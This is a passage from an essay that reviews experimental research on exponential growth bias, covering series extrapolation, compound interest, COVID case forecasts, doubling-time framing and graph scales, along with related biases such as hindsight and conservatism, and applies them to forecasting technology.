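The other students, who were asked in which year the series would fall to a stated level, did better still. The correct answer was always 1980, and even students a quarter of the way up from the bottom of the group said 1980 or 1982. Technology forecasters often ask when a quantity will reach some level, though the quantity is usually rising.

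These results also rule out the idea that people simply draw a straight line through the values they see. In the example above, the index drops by 694 in the last year shown, so a straight line would take it to −291 the year after. People who extrapolated linearly would therefore have predicted too steep a fall, but most students predicted too gentle a one. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested that people judge the rate of growth from the differences between successive values. The biggest differences come at the beginning of a falling series, where subjects can see them, but at the end of a rising series, after the part they are shown. A falling series also can't go below zero, so subjects have far fewer numbers to choose from.

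The advantage was smaller with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar drew a rising and a falling curve on the same chart, both of which would reach its edge at the same moment, and asked 27 other students which would get there first. The students chose the falling curve 67% of the time, but showed no preference for the gentlest curves.

The students in these experiments also had to guess the rule, so Jones's objection applies here. But it does not easily explain the difference between the rising and falling series. If people had merely been unwilling to assume an exponential rule, they should have been unwilling in both cases.

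Many trends can be expressed as either a rising or a falling quantity. Timmers and Wagenaar mention describing population growth as square miles per person, or rising crime as the average time between two crimes. Progress in computing can likewise be measured in calculations per dollar, which rise, or dollars per calculation, which fall. A fall in the price of a computation from $3,000 to nine cents in thirty years probably seems less outlandish to most readers than a 32,768-fold rise in what the same money buys.

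People extrapolate exponential growth less accurately when they see more values from the same stretch of a curve. Wagenaar and Timmers found this with 128 psychology students at Leiden, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. All of the students saw series that covered the same range, but in different numbers of steps. For one series, some saw 3, 20 and 148, and others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. Both versions lie on the same exponential curve, so the correct estimate for both was about 8,100. The students who saw three values gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven.

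This result counts against an early version of Jones's theory, in which people fit the simplest polynomial that passes through all the values. Such a polynomial reaches 737 when fitted to three values and 4,035 when fitted to seven, so people should have given higher answers after seeing more values. It fits better with the idea that people go by the differences between successive values, which are smaller when the steps are smaller. Nobody in the experiment was very sensitive to the rate of growth, and β was close to zero in every group. Wagenaar and Timmers wrote that seeing a few widely spaced values just gives people the general feeling that "it is going to be a large number".

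If the same holds for technology, someone who sees a slightly better model every few months could judge growth to be slower than someone who sees only three products from three decades. This is a guess, because the experiment used only made-up number series and gave people 20 seconds per question. But it would help explain why insiders don't always expect more progress than outsiders.

### Measuring the bias with interest rates

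Economists usually study exponential growth bias with questions about savings and loans at a stated interest rate, so each question has a correct answer. Many researchers have found the bias in the laboratory, including McKenzie and Liersch (2011), who studied how people misjudge the growth of savings.

To say how biased someone is, Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, use a parameter that they also call α, although it is unrelated to Wagenaar and Sagaria's. If one dollar grows at a rate i for T periods, a person with a given α believes that it will become

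(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) × i × T

If α is 1, the second term disappears, leaving the correct formula for compound interest. If α is 0, the formula becomes 1 + iT, which is simple interest, so the person believes that growth is linear. People with values in between account for some of the compounding.

Levy and Tasoff estimated α for 48 students at the Claremont Colleges in California who answered 32 questions without a calculator. The average was 0.65, and 16% of the students were fully biased, with an α of 0. In samples representing the American population, the average was 0.60, the median was 0.53 and about a third of people were fully biased, even though participants could use tools and get help.

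The effect of compounding isn't proportional to α, so someone with an α of 0.65 can still fall far short of the right answer. The table shows the growth factor that people with different values of α would expect over thirty years, at an ordinary investment return and at the rate of a technology that doubles every two years.

| α | Growth of 10% a year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully biased) | 4.0 | 13 |
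| 0.53 (median American) | 6.1 | 390 |
| 0.65 (average student) | 7.7 | 1,280 |
| 1 (correct) | 17.4 | 32,768 |

At 10% a year, the average student accounts for only about a quarter of what compounding adds to simple interest. The student's estimate for the technology is too low by a factor of 26.

The difference looks less dramatic when expressed in years. By the same formula, the average student would expect the technology to take about 44 years to grow 32,768-fold, and the median American would expect 52, when it takes 30. A fully biased person would expect about 79,000 years. So people with an ordinary degree of bias expect a capability a decade or two later than it arrives, and only those with a fully linear view say "never". If these figures apply to technology, exponential growth bias alone explains a confident "impossible" from perhaps a third of the public, and anyone else who says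 it must have other reasons.

They may not apply, however, because Levy and Tasoff measured α with questions about interest, and people seem to do worse when growth is faster. Keren's Canadian subjects faced a growth rate of 70% and gave a median answer below what simple interest would give, which corresponds to an α below 0. Keren's subjects also extrapolated prices, while Levy and Tasoff's answered for money with no time limit, and any of these differences could have mattered.

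The same bias can also make people overestimate how much they need at the start to reach a target. To have $10,000 after thirty years at 10% interest, an investor needs to put in $573 today. Someone who thinks in simple interest will say $2,500. Levy and Tasoff included questions like this, where underestimating growth should lead to an answer that is too high. The median answer on them was about 21% too high, and on the other questions it was about 29% too low. A forecaster making the equivalent mistake would think that a technology must already be far advanced, or be improving at an extraordinary rate, to reach some level within thirty years.

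### Bias and household finances

People who underestimate compound interest can be expected to borrow too much, because they don't see how fast a debt will grow, and to save too little, because they don't see how much their savings will earn. Stango and Zinman (2009) looked for these effects in the 1977 and 1983 Survey of Consumer Finances, a large American survey that included a question about interest on a loan. According to Levy and Tasoff, Stango and Zinman found that people who made larger errors on this question had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, held less of their money in shares and had lower net worth. They did not have more long-term debt than other people. In a later survey by Goda and colleagues (2015), unbiased people had about 40% more in savings by retirement age than otherwise similar people who were fully biased, a difference of about $50,000.

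These are correlations, so they don't establish that the bias caused the poor finances. People who are bad at interest questions may also be bad at other financial decisions, and people with more money get more practice with interest. Stango and Zinman (2011) have somewhat better evidence that the bias itself costs people money. Before American law made lenders disclose the annual percentage rate on loans, people who made larger errors paid higher rates on their personal loans. The gap narrowed after the law came in, which would make sense if lenders had been charging more to people who couldn't work out the rate themselves.

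The household studies matter for judging forecasts mainly because they suggest that the error extends beyond students answering unusual questions in a hurry. Many borrowers and savers get compound interest wrong, even though they have good reason to get it right and years in which to learn.

### Not knowing that one is biased

People who misjudge exponential growth could avoid most of the harm by using a calculator or asking someone who understands it. Levy and Tasoff designed their experiment to test whether people realise they need help.

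Each of the 32 questions described two assets and asked for the missing number that would make them equal in value. In the simplest kind, one asset starts at a given sum and grows at a given rate for a given number of periods, and the other doesn't grow. The computer picked one question at random, and the student earned up to $25 depending on the answer's accuracy. An error of 10% reduced the payment by $1, an error of 30% reduced it by $9, and an error of 50% or more reduced it to zero.

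Before answering for money, the students looked at all the questions and said how much they would pay for the correct answer to each. A few students could then buy the answer at a random price if that price was no higher than their bid. Bidding too low risks missing a bargain and bidding too high risks overpaying, so the best bid is exactly what the answer is worth. For example, a student who expects to earn $9.50 without help should bid $15.50. The students had to solve this example before they could begin.

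Without help, the students earned $11.33 on average. The correct answer would have earned them $25, so it was worth $13.67 on average, but they bid an average of only $5.70. By this measure 86% were overconfident, and those with the strongest exponential growth bias tended to be the most overconfident. A dislike of doing sums or taking risks doesn't explain the low bids, because either should have led students to bid more than the answer was worth.

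Levy and Tasoff also considered whether the students knew they made mistakes but thought these fell equally above and below the right answer. Students who believed this should have bid about $11, still nearly twice the actual bids. The students must therefore have underestimated how scattered their answers were, and also not known that they tended to err in one direction.

The students also overestimated how much a spreadsheet would help them. They bid about $4.50 to use one, and on nearly half of the questions they bid as much for the spreadsheet as for the correct answer. The 36 students who were allowed to use the spreadsheet earned an average of $11.47, only 14 cents more than those without it. With so few students, the true benefit could have been as much as about $2.30, but that is still only about half of what they were willing to pay. The students with the spreadsheet also had a higher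 average α, at 0.75, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The spreadsheet could do all the necessary arithmetic, so the students must have had trouble setting up the problem. People may therefore need more than a suitable tool to follow the advice to work out the doublings before calling something impossible. Those who are sure of their intuitive answer also have no reason to work anything out. However, these students were unpractised and had not seen the spreadsheet before they bid for it, and most of their problems were harder than doubling a number fifteen times.

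### Extrapolating a series and judging a real trend

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose an exponential series and either told people its rate or expected them to assume it would continue. A forecaster has to find out whether the growth is exponential and how long it will last. The experiments therefore test how people judge growth once the first two of the three steps from curve to capability are settled. They do not test the third step, which is whether reaching a certain level would bring the capability.

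The researchers knew that real growth is less regular than an exponential curve. Timmers and Wagenaar listed population, crime and prices as examples, but added that they weren't claiming these always grow exponentially. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the real processes they have in mind have a limited capacity to grow. They suggest that a logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and flattens towards a ceiling, may describe these processes better over the long run.

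That makes low estimates seem more reasonable. Suppose the pollution index had been real and had levelled off at 1,000 by 1979. A guess of 403 would have been too low by a factor of 2.5, while the correct exponential extrapolation, 22,026, would have been too high by a factor of 22. Many kinds of growth slow down, so a habit of expecting less than the curve implies could serve people well outside the laboratory. This defence doesn't apply to Keren's subjects or Levy and Tasoff's, who knew the rate and only had to apply it. But correcting the bias would improve a forecast only if the growth continued for long enough, and would make it worse in a case like the levelled-off index.

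## Experiments on correcting the error

The advice to think about exponential growth assumes that doing so improves people's judgment. Before 2020 there was little evidence of this. Studies had found the bias among people with mathematical training and people paid for correct answers. Levy and Tasoff tried a simple graphical aid on a representative sample of Americans, and it made no difference. During the coronavirus pandemic, researchers could study how people judged a quantity that was doubling every few days and that nearly everybody was following. Even so, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, searched five databases and found only about a dozen studies of how people judge the growth of epidemics, with methods too varied for the results to be combined statistically.

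### Warnings and intermediate steps

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments from the second half of March 2020. The participants were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, they guessed how many cases the country had had on each of the past five days. The average guesses formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives' guesses rose less steeply than liberals', so what people had heard about the virus probably mattered as well as their grasp of growth.

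In the second experiment, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a constant pace, and that the number in the United States was doubling every three days. Their guesses about the previous week curved upwards more than those of the other half, but were still below the real figures. The participants who read the warning also supported social distancing more strongly (p = 0.019, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time if the warning had no effect).

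This experiment is the closest anyone came to testing the advice to think about exponential growth, but its warning both cautioned people against linear thinking and told them the doubling time. The advice alone doesn't include the doubling time, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the caution helps without it.

In the third, cleaner experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then had to predict the number 15 days later. Half of them answered straight away. The other half first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12, so that each step required just one doubling. Their final estimates were on average 173% higher than the first half's, or 2.7 times as high, a difference of about one and a half doublings out of the five that fit into 15 days. This group also supported distancing more, although Lammers and colleagues report only that the difference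 was statistically significant (p = 0.024), not how large it was.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, adapted the third experiment for 128 German political science students in November 2020. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 three days later, and they estimated the total for 9 April without a calculator. Half also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and had space to write down the intermediate results. Their average estimate was 142% higher than the other students'.

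Most of these students had only recently finished school mathematics, and German politicians had been warning them about exponential growth for months. Without help, they still underestimated it about as badly as the Americans had in March. Jäckle and Ettensperger concluded that repeating the phrase "exponential growth" does hardly any good, and that speakers should always add a short series of projected numbers. Readers will probably also judge technological growth better if they see the doublings written out than if they are only told that progress is exponential.

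Both results call for caution. When Jäckle and Ettensperger reanalysed the American data, they found implausibly high estimates even at the first step, where participants only had to double a number once. They suspect that 10–15% of the participants hadn't read the question properly or were clicking at random. Careless answers push an average up, because a guess can be a million too high but can't fall below zero. Random assignment should have spread the careless participants over both groups, so they don't explain away the effect, but they make its size unreliable. In the German experiment, the students who got help also got a strong hint that the growth was exponential, so the steps may not account for the whole effect.

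The effect on opinions looks fragile too. The German students who got help approved of limits on social contact by about 0.8 points more on a ten-point scale, but the help didn't significantly affect their approval of closing restaurants, wearing masks or teaching partly online. If an intervention does nothing and researchers test it on four independent outcomes, there is almost a one in five chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% threshold. Even if the effect is real, stronger support for a policy isn't evidence of a better forecast.

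### Feedback and ready-made forecasts

*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) compared several aids in one experiment with 700 Mechanical Turk workers in India. Participants saw the number of cases in an unnamed country on days 0, 5 and 10 (338, 1,312 and 4,661) and could earn a bonus for predicting the number on day 35 to within 5%. The country was the United States, which had 556,676 cases on day 35.

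People who made a single guess for day 35 averaged 33,325, while those who worked up to it in five steps averaged 118,844, 3.6 times as high but still less than a quarter of the real figure. Another group did the five steps with plain numbers and no mention of a disease. Their predictions did not differ significantly, so hopes of a vaccine can't have been the main reason for the low estimates.

Two further groups saw the actual number after each step, either in figures or on a graph. A last group saw a statistical model's forecast range before each guess. All three groups' final answers averaged between 480,000 and 501,000 and no longer showed a statistically detectable bias. In an experiment with 631 Indian participants, Banerjee and colleagues also found that feedback and forecast ranges eliminated the bias. Earlier research had found that more frequent forecasting alone reduced it only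 modestly.

These results may not show a cure, because the groups' tasks were not equally hard. Those who received feedback already knew the true figure for day 30 when they predicted day 35, so their last forecast covered five days instead of 25. Those with the forecast range only had to pick a number inside it. People forecasting technology in 2050 today don't have the figure for 2045. Practice on old data might still train people to make better long forecasts, but Banerjee and Majumdar did not test this by giving their participants a new series afterwards.

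### Doubling times instead of growth rates

A simpler remedy is to describe the growth differently. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, put the same questions in different forms to 459 students at Swiss universities. They left out students of mathematics, science and engineering, and asked for intuitive answers without a calculator. Some students read that a country has 974 infections and that the number grows by 26% a day, then estimated how many people will have been infected in 30 days. The correct answer is about a million. Their median answer was 15,000, and 90% answered too low. Other students read that the number doubles every three days, which is the same rate of growth. Their median answer was 256,000, and 67% answered too low.

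The doubling time helps because it breaks the problem into sums that people can do in their heads. Thirty days contain ten doublings, which multiply a number by 1,024 and take 974 to about a million. A student given the growth rate has to multiply by 1.26 thirty times. It is tempting to add 26% of the original number thirty times instead, which gives about 8,600, and the median answer in this group was less than twice that. The median among students given the doubling time happens to be exactly 1,000 doubled eight times. Perhaps the typical student used the right method but lost count, or stopped when the numbers began to seem implausibly large.

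Schonger and Sele also asked about slower growth, at 9% a day (doubling every eight days), and about the effect of slowing the disease from the faster rate to this one. They asked some students for a number of cases and others for a length of time. The table shows the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

| Question | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time | Correct answer |
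|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) | about 1,000,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) | about 13,000 |
| Days until a million cases, fast growth | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) | 30 |
| Days until a million cases, slow growth | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) | 80 |
| Cases avoided in 30 days by slowing the growth | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) | about 985,000 |
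| Days gained before a million cases | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) | 50 |

An answer counts as biased if it underestimates the growth even slightly, so about half of the answers would count if people's errors fell evenly in both directions. A share of 67% is therefore less alarming than it sounds, and a share of 21% means that the other 79% either overestimated the growth or got it exactly right.

Asking "when" worked much better than asking "how much". A student who knows that it takes ten doublings to get from a thousand to a million only needs to multiply ten by the doubling time, whether that is three days or eight. Miscounting the doublings also matters less, because someone who counts eight instead of ten will be wrong by a factor of four about the number of cases but only by a fifth about the date. Technology forecasts usually concern dates, so this result is encouraging, provided the forecaster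 knows what level the capability requires.

Students did worst when comparing two growth rates. Of those who were asked this question first, most estimated fewer avoided cases than the difference between their own two forecasts implied. Someone who has learned to double correctly may therefore still fail to see how much it matters whether a technology doubles every two years or every three.

Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. Of those who had to give a number of cases, 83% of the group with growth rates and 91% of the group with doubling times thought that most other participants had answered too low. In their later article on the same data, Schonger and Sele compare this to an optical illusion, which still deceives people who know it is an illusion. They recommend calculating instead of relying on intuition, and suggest the rule of 72, which turns a growth rate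 into a doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage. For 9% growth, this correctly gives eight periods. The rule is less accurate for fast growth. At 41% a year, it gives 1.8 years, but the true doubling time is two.

They also describe some misconceptions that stop people from recognising exponential growth. Many people think exponential growth is always fast, so they overlook it in its slow early stages. Others think all growth is either linear or exponential, and would call any accelerating growth exponential. The second mistake could lead a forecaster to extrapolate much too far.

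Suppose the median student given the doubling time treated technology the same way and counted eight doublings for every ten. This is like mistaking a doubling time of 24 months for one of 30, so a level 30 years away would seem about 37 years away. The median student given only the growth rate counted about four doublings in ten and would expect to wait about 76 years, probably longer than they will live. Nobody has checked whether the error scales up like this, but if it does, giving people the doubling time would reduce the error in their forecast from about 46 years to about 7.

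### Linear and logarithmic graphs

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so people ought to be able to extend it by eye. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues tested this in April 2020 with 122 volunteers recruited through social media (*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 2021). After a short explanation of linear and logarithmic scales, the volunteers saw graphs of the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis was either linear or logarithmic and ended at either 1,000 or 10,000.

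The worst underestimates came from linear graphs with the taller axis, where the whole curve was in the bottom tenth of the graph. On logarithmic graphs, the height of the axis made no difference. Estimates from logarithmic graphs were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day, and better than estimates from linear graphs for the one that averaged 34%. For faster epidemics, they were mostly no better than estimates from linear graphs with the shorter axis. Part of the error with linear graphs therefore comes from the choice of axis.

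Other researchers had found that logarithmic graphs confuse people, and Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, offer a good explanation for the disagreement. They showed 99 students in Vilnius made-up case numbers for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on either a logarithmic or a linear graph. Some questions tested whether the students could read the graph. One point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis, which means roughly 300. Only 42% of the students with this graph got it right, and the usual mistake was to say 500. With the linear graph, 86% got it right. Asked in which of two periods cases had risen more, 42% of students answered correctly with the logarithmic graph and 95% with the linear one.

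For prediction, the result was the opposite. When students were asked whether the Czech outbreak was more likely to develop like the Spanish one or the much smaller Finnish one, 96% of those with the logarithmic graph answered correctly, compared with 60% of those with the linear graph. The students also estimated the number of Czech cases on day 10. The correct answer was 640, but on average students with the linear graph guessed too low and those with the logarithmic graph too high. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues consider an overestimate less harmful in an epidemic. That is reasonable when the danger is reacting too late, but someone who wants to know whether a technology will arrive by 2050 has no reason to prefer one error to the other.

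The students then saw two slides of explanation and answered the same questions again. With the linear graph, the average estimate for day 10 rose from 282 to 406 among students of foreign languages, and from 414 to 615 among students of computer science. Before the lesson, the two groups had not differed significantly on any question, so a mathematical background seems to have helped students learn from the explanation more than it helped them answer without it. However, the new graphs also had extra labels and gridlines, and no group repeated the questions without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second, slower look.

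The type of graph may affect people's opinions less than their estimates. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw a linear graph of the country's cases, another a logarithmic graph, and the third no graph. All three groups supported the stay-at-home instruction equally and had the same expectations about when people could go back to work. But 54% of respondents gave the policy the highest possible score, which left little room for a graph to raise support, and most had probably already seen dozens of such graphs. Sevi and colleagues caution that the result may not hold elsewhere, but where people have already made up their minds, changing the graph's scale is unlikely to change much.

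### Following the curve and predicting events

In most of these experiments, an estimate counts as better if it is closer to the exponential curve, but the real epidemic stopped following that curve within weeks. A German student who followed the instructions perfectly would have doubled 50,000 five times and predicted 1.6 million American infections for 9 April. In the data Banerjee and Majumdar used, the count was only about 557,000 two days later, so the student's prediction would have been at least 2.8 times the actual count.

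Banerjee and Majumdar compared their participants' guesses with the actual number of cases. Cases had multiplied by 3.55 between day 5 and day 10. Anyone who kept multiplying by 3.55 every five days would have predicted about 2.6 million for day 35, which is 4.7 times too high. Guesses made in a single step were too low by a factor of about 17, so multiplying would have been much more accurate than intuition. But guesses made with intermediate steps were too low by a factor of only 4.7. Growth had slowed over the 25 days, so an exact extrapolation was no more accurate than the average guess of this group, which was still clearly biased.

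Participants had little opportunity to show whether they could anticipate a slowdown. The Swiss students had to take the growth rate as fixed. The epidemics that Hutzler and colleagues invented slowed gradually, but the researchers asked for a single number, not a range or a probability. Boz‑Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024), in *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, came somewhat closer to testing this by showing people pairs of graphs with linear, exponential or levelling-off trends and asking them to choose between the two based on how they expected the trends to continue. Someone judging a technology often faces a harder task, because they must predict when exponential growth will end while the curve may still look exponential.

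None of the coronavirus forecasts reached further than a few months ahead. Ten doublings in 30 days and fifteen in 30 years involve similar arithmetic, but a doubling time has far more time to change over three decades. The participants also answered minutes after receiving help, so it is unclear whether they would have remembered to count doublings unprompted a year later. A lesson in doubling could conceivably even make some forecasts worse, if people who have just learned how quickly a curve can rise become less inclined to ask what might stop it.

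## Other biases that make large advances seem implausible, or too plausible

Someone who correctly doubles a number fifteen times may still refuse to believe the answer, or believe it too readily. The columnist who could not imagine anyone taking a computer fishing had already allowed for any fall in price, so exponential growth bias doesn't explain his mistake. Writers on the future have proposed other biases from famous failed predictions. Psychologists have demonstrated several more in experiments, but mostly with poker chips, word counts and old wars, so applying them to technology takes some guesswork. The self-replicating molecular machines that Kurzweil expected within 25 years make a good test case, because they sound outlandish and he had a growth argument for them.

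### Strangeness, nerve and imagination

*Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) asks why people call things absurd. Yudkowsky suggests that the absurdity heuristic is the converse of a habit psychologists already knew about, judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. An egg that unscrambles itself and a thinking machine both seem improbable because they resemble nothing in our experience. He also suspects that people object more strongly when an absurd claim could be an attempt to cheat them, as when a stranger promises that a little blue man will bring a pot of gold in exchange for their wallet. He offers no experiment to support either idea.

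The heuristic of dismissing claims that sound absurd usually works, because most such claims, like an object falling upwards, are false. According to Yudkowsky, it fails when people ignore better information they have. A helium balloon does rise, and anyone who can calculate how fast should trust the calculation. Similarly, bacteria build copies of themselves out of molecules, so physics clearly allows something like self-replicating molecular machines, and someone who remembers this has good reason not to dismiss such machines as science fiction. The heuristic also fails when the familiar features of the world change over the period in question, which Yudkowsky thinks they usually do within fifty years.

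Yudkowsky points out that many events of the twentieth century would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth, but none broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. He therefore does not conclude that anything can happen. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the law as people understood it then, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. The objection is correct, but it gives little reason to think a perpetual-motion machine could work.

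The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had offered a different explanation in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. He blamed many bad predictions on a "failure of nerve", in which a forecaster has the necessary facts but won't accept what they imply. In a discussion reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), he recalls the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. A chemist with the same failing might accept that every reaction a molecular machine needs is possible, yet refuse to believe that the machine could be built.

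Clarke used "failure of imagination" to mean being unable to conceive of something that the known facts do not yet include. His example is the chief engineer of the British Post Office, who was asked whether the telephone had any use in England. He replied that the Americans needed it but the British did not, because they had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer accepted that the telephone worked, but he could only picture it doing a job that boys already did cheaply. Someone who thinks of molecular machines as a new way to run an ordinary factory could underestimate them in the same way, and a growth curve would not correct the mistake.

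Clarke's labels describe how a forecast failed more than they explain why. Newcomb argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. The geometry is correct, but it didn't rule out lighter engines or better wings. Nobody can tell whether he lacked courage or trusted his argument too far, and a forecaster about to make the same mistake will think they are being rigorous.

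### Availability, conservatism and hindsight

Psychologists have better evidence for the availability heuristic, which is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so words of the second kind must be at least as common, but "ing" words are much easier to think of.

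Most people can't think of a single molecular machine or any of the steps towards one, so availability should make the forecast seem unlikely. It could make other technologies seem more likely. Someone who has watched dozens of films about robots can picture a robot butler more easily than a cheaper way of making cement, regardless of which is closer to the market. Availability therefore explains some dismissals, but it doesn't suggest that people underrate new technology in general.

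In this research, conservatism means revising beliefs too little when new evidence arrives. The American psychologist Ward Edwards studied it in the 1960s with two bookbags of poker chips. One held 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other 300 red and 700 blue. Suppose the experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight reds and four blues. Most people put the chance that this is the mainly red bag at about 70%, but the correct answer is 97%.

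The mainly red bag is 7/3 times as likely as the other to yield a red chip, so each red chip multiplies the odds on that bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Eight reds and four blues leave a surplus of four reds, so the odds are (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1. An answer of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would justify, so people were treating a surplus of four chips as if it were one. This fits the rough rule in Edwards's *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968) that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should. Edwards thought people understood each chip well enough but were bad at combining them.

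Suppose, as a made-up example, that someone gives molecular machines a 5% chance, and laboratories then report four independent advances, each of which should triple the odds. The estimate should rise to 81%. If the person counts the four advances as one, it rises only to about 14%, and they will still call the idea unlikely while feeling they have kept an open mind.

Later research makes it doubtful that people usually underreact to news about distant technologies. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found that conservatism decreased when each piece of evidence was less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two decks with different shares of spades and diamonds, and asked which deck it had come from.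 People reacted too little to the card when the decks differed greatly, as in the older experiments, but treated it as about twice as informative as it was when the decks were almost the same.

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern among basketball fans and in the prices of stock options, which reflect what traders expect of the market. Traders overreacted to news when an option was months from expiring, and stopped only in about the last two weeks. Traders can learn little from today's news about where the market will be in three months. The public can probably learn even less from it about a machine that may exist in thirty years, so people may well make too much of each new demonstration.

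Two other papers suggest the same. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that people underreacted when they had to work out a hidden fact, such as which bag the chips came from, but overreacted when they used the same evidence to predict what would happen next. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024), a mathematical model of limited attention predicts overreaction in complex settings, and technology is certainly complex. Conservatism is still a good explanation for why someone ignores a large body of strong evidence, but it is a poor explanation for how someone reacts to a few headlines.

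Hindsight bias affects how people see the past, and so what they expect of the future. The classic demonstration is Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who read only the account gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who were also told that the British had won gave them 57%. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among students told no outcome.

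Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four stories, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In every one, hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In another experiment, he asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Both failed studies, one of which tested 431 Brazilians, also looked at depression, and their results are described in such similar words that they may come from the same people. Hindsight bias is probably real, but the classic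 experiment may produce it less reliably than its fame suggests.

In Fischhoff's data, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. At that rate, an invention that seemed to have a one-in-five chance beforehand will seem, once it exists, to have had a one-in-three chance. Someone who remembers the last fifty years as a series of fairly predictable steps will think molecular machines don't fit how technology develops. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

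The bias can also make people too ready to believe predictions of large advances. Someone who now thinks cheap computing made the modern search engine inevitable may assume that a fall in some other price guarantees a similar success.

Hindsight bias could have affected Clarke as well. The students in Fischhoff's experiment also rated the relevance of each detail of the story on a seven-point scale. One detail was that British officers learned caution after their early defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.8 on average, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Clarke knew that aeroplanes had flown, which would have made the early writings on aeronautics seem more conclusive to him than they did to Newcomb, who had also seen many flying machines fail.

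### Detailed stories, remembered successes and interested forecasters

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability that either one happens. People who judge otherwise commit what Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. They tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

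The LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy* advises readers to count the details a favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Kurzweil's forecast that people will copy the brain is easier to picture when he adds that tiny robots will do the scanning, but the added detail makes the forecast less likely to be right. A story with eight details, each 90% likely if the earlier ones hold, has a 43% chance of being entirely right.

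The congress experiment could also be evidence that people dismiss possibilities too readily. Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have answered too high, or those who read only about the suspension may have answered too low because they could not think of anything that would cause it. If they did answer too low, a detailed story helps by showing a sceptic one way an event could happen. A reader can reasonably find molecular machines of some kind more plausible after hearing one proposed design, as long as they don't then count on that particular design.

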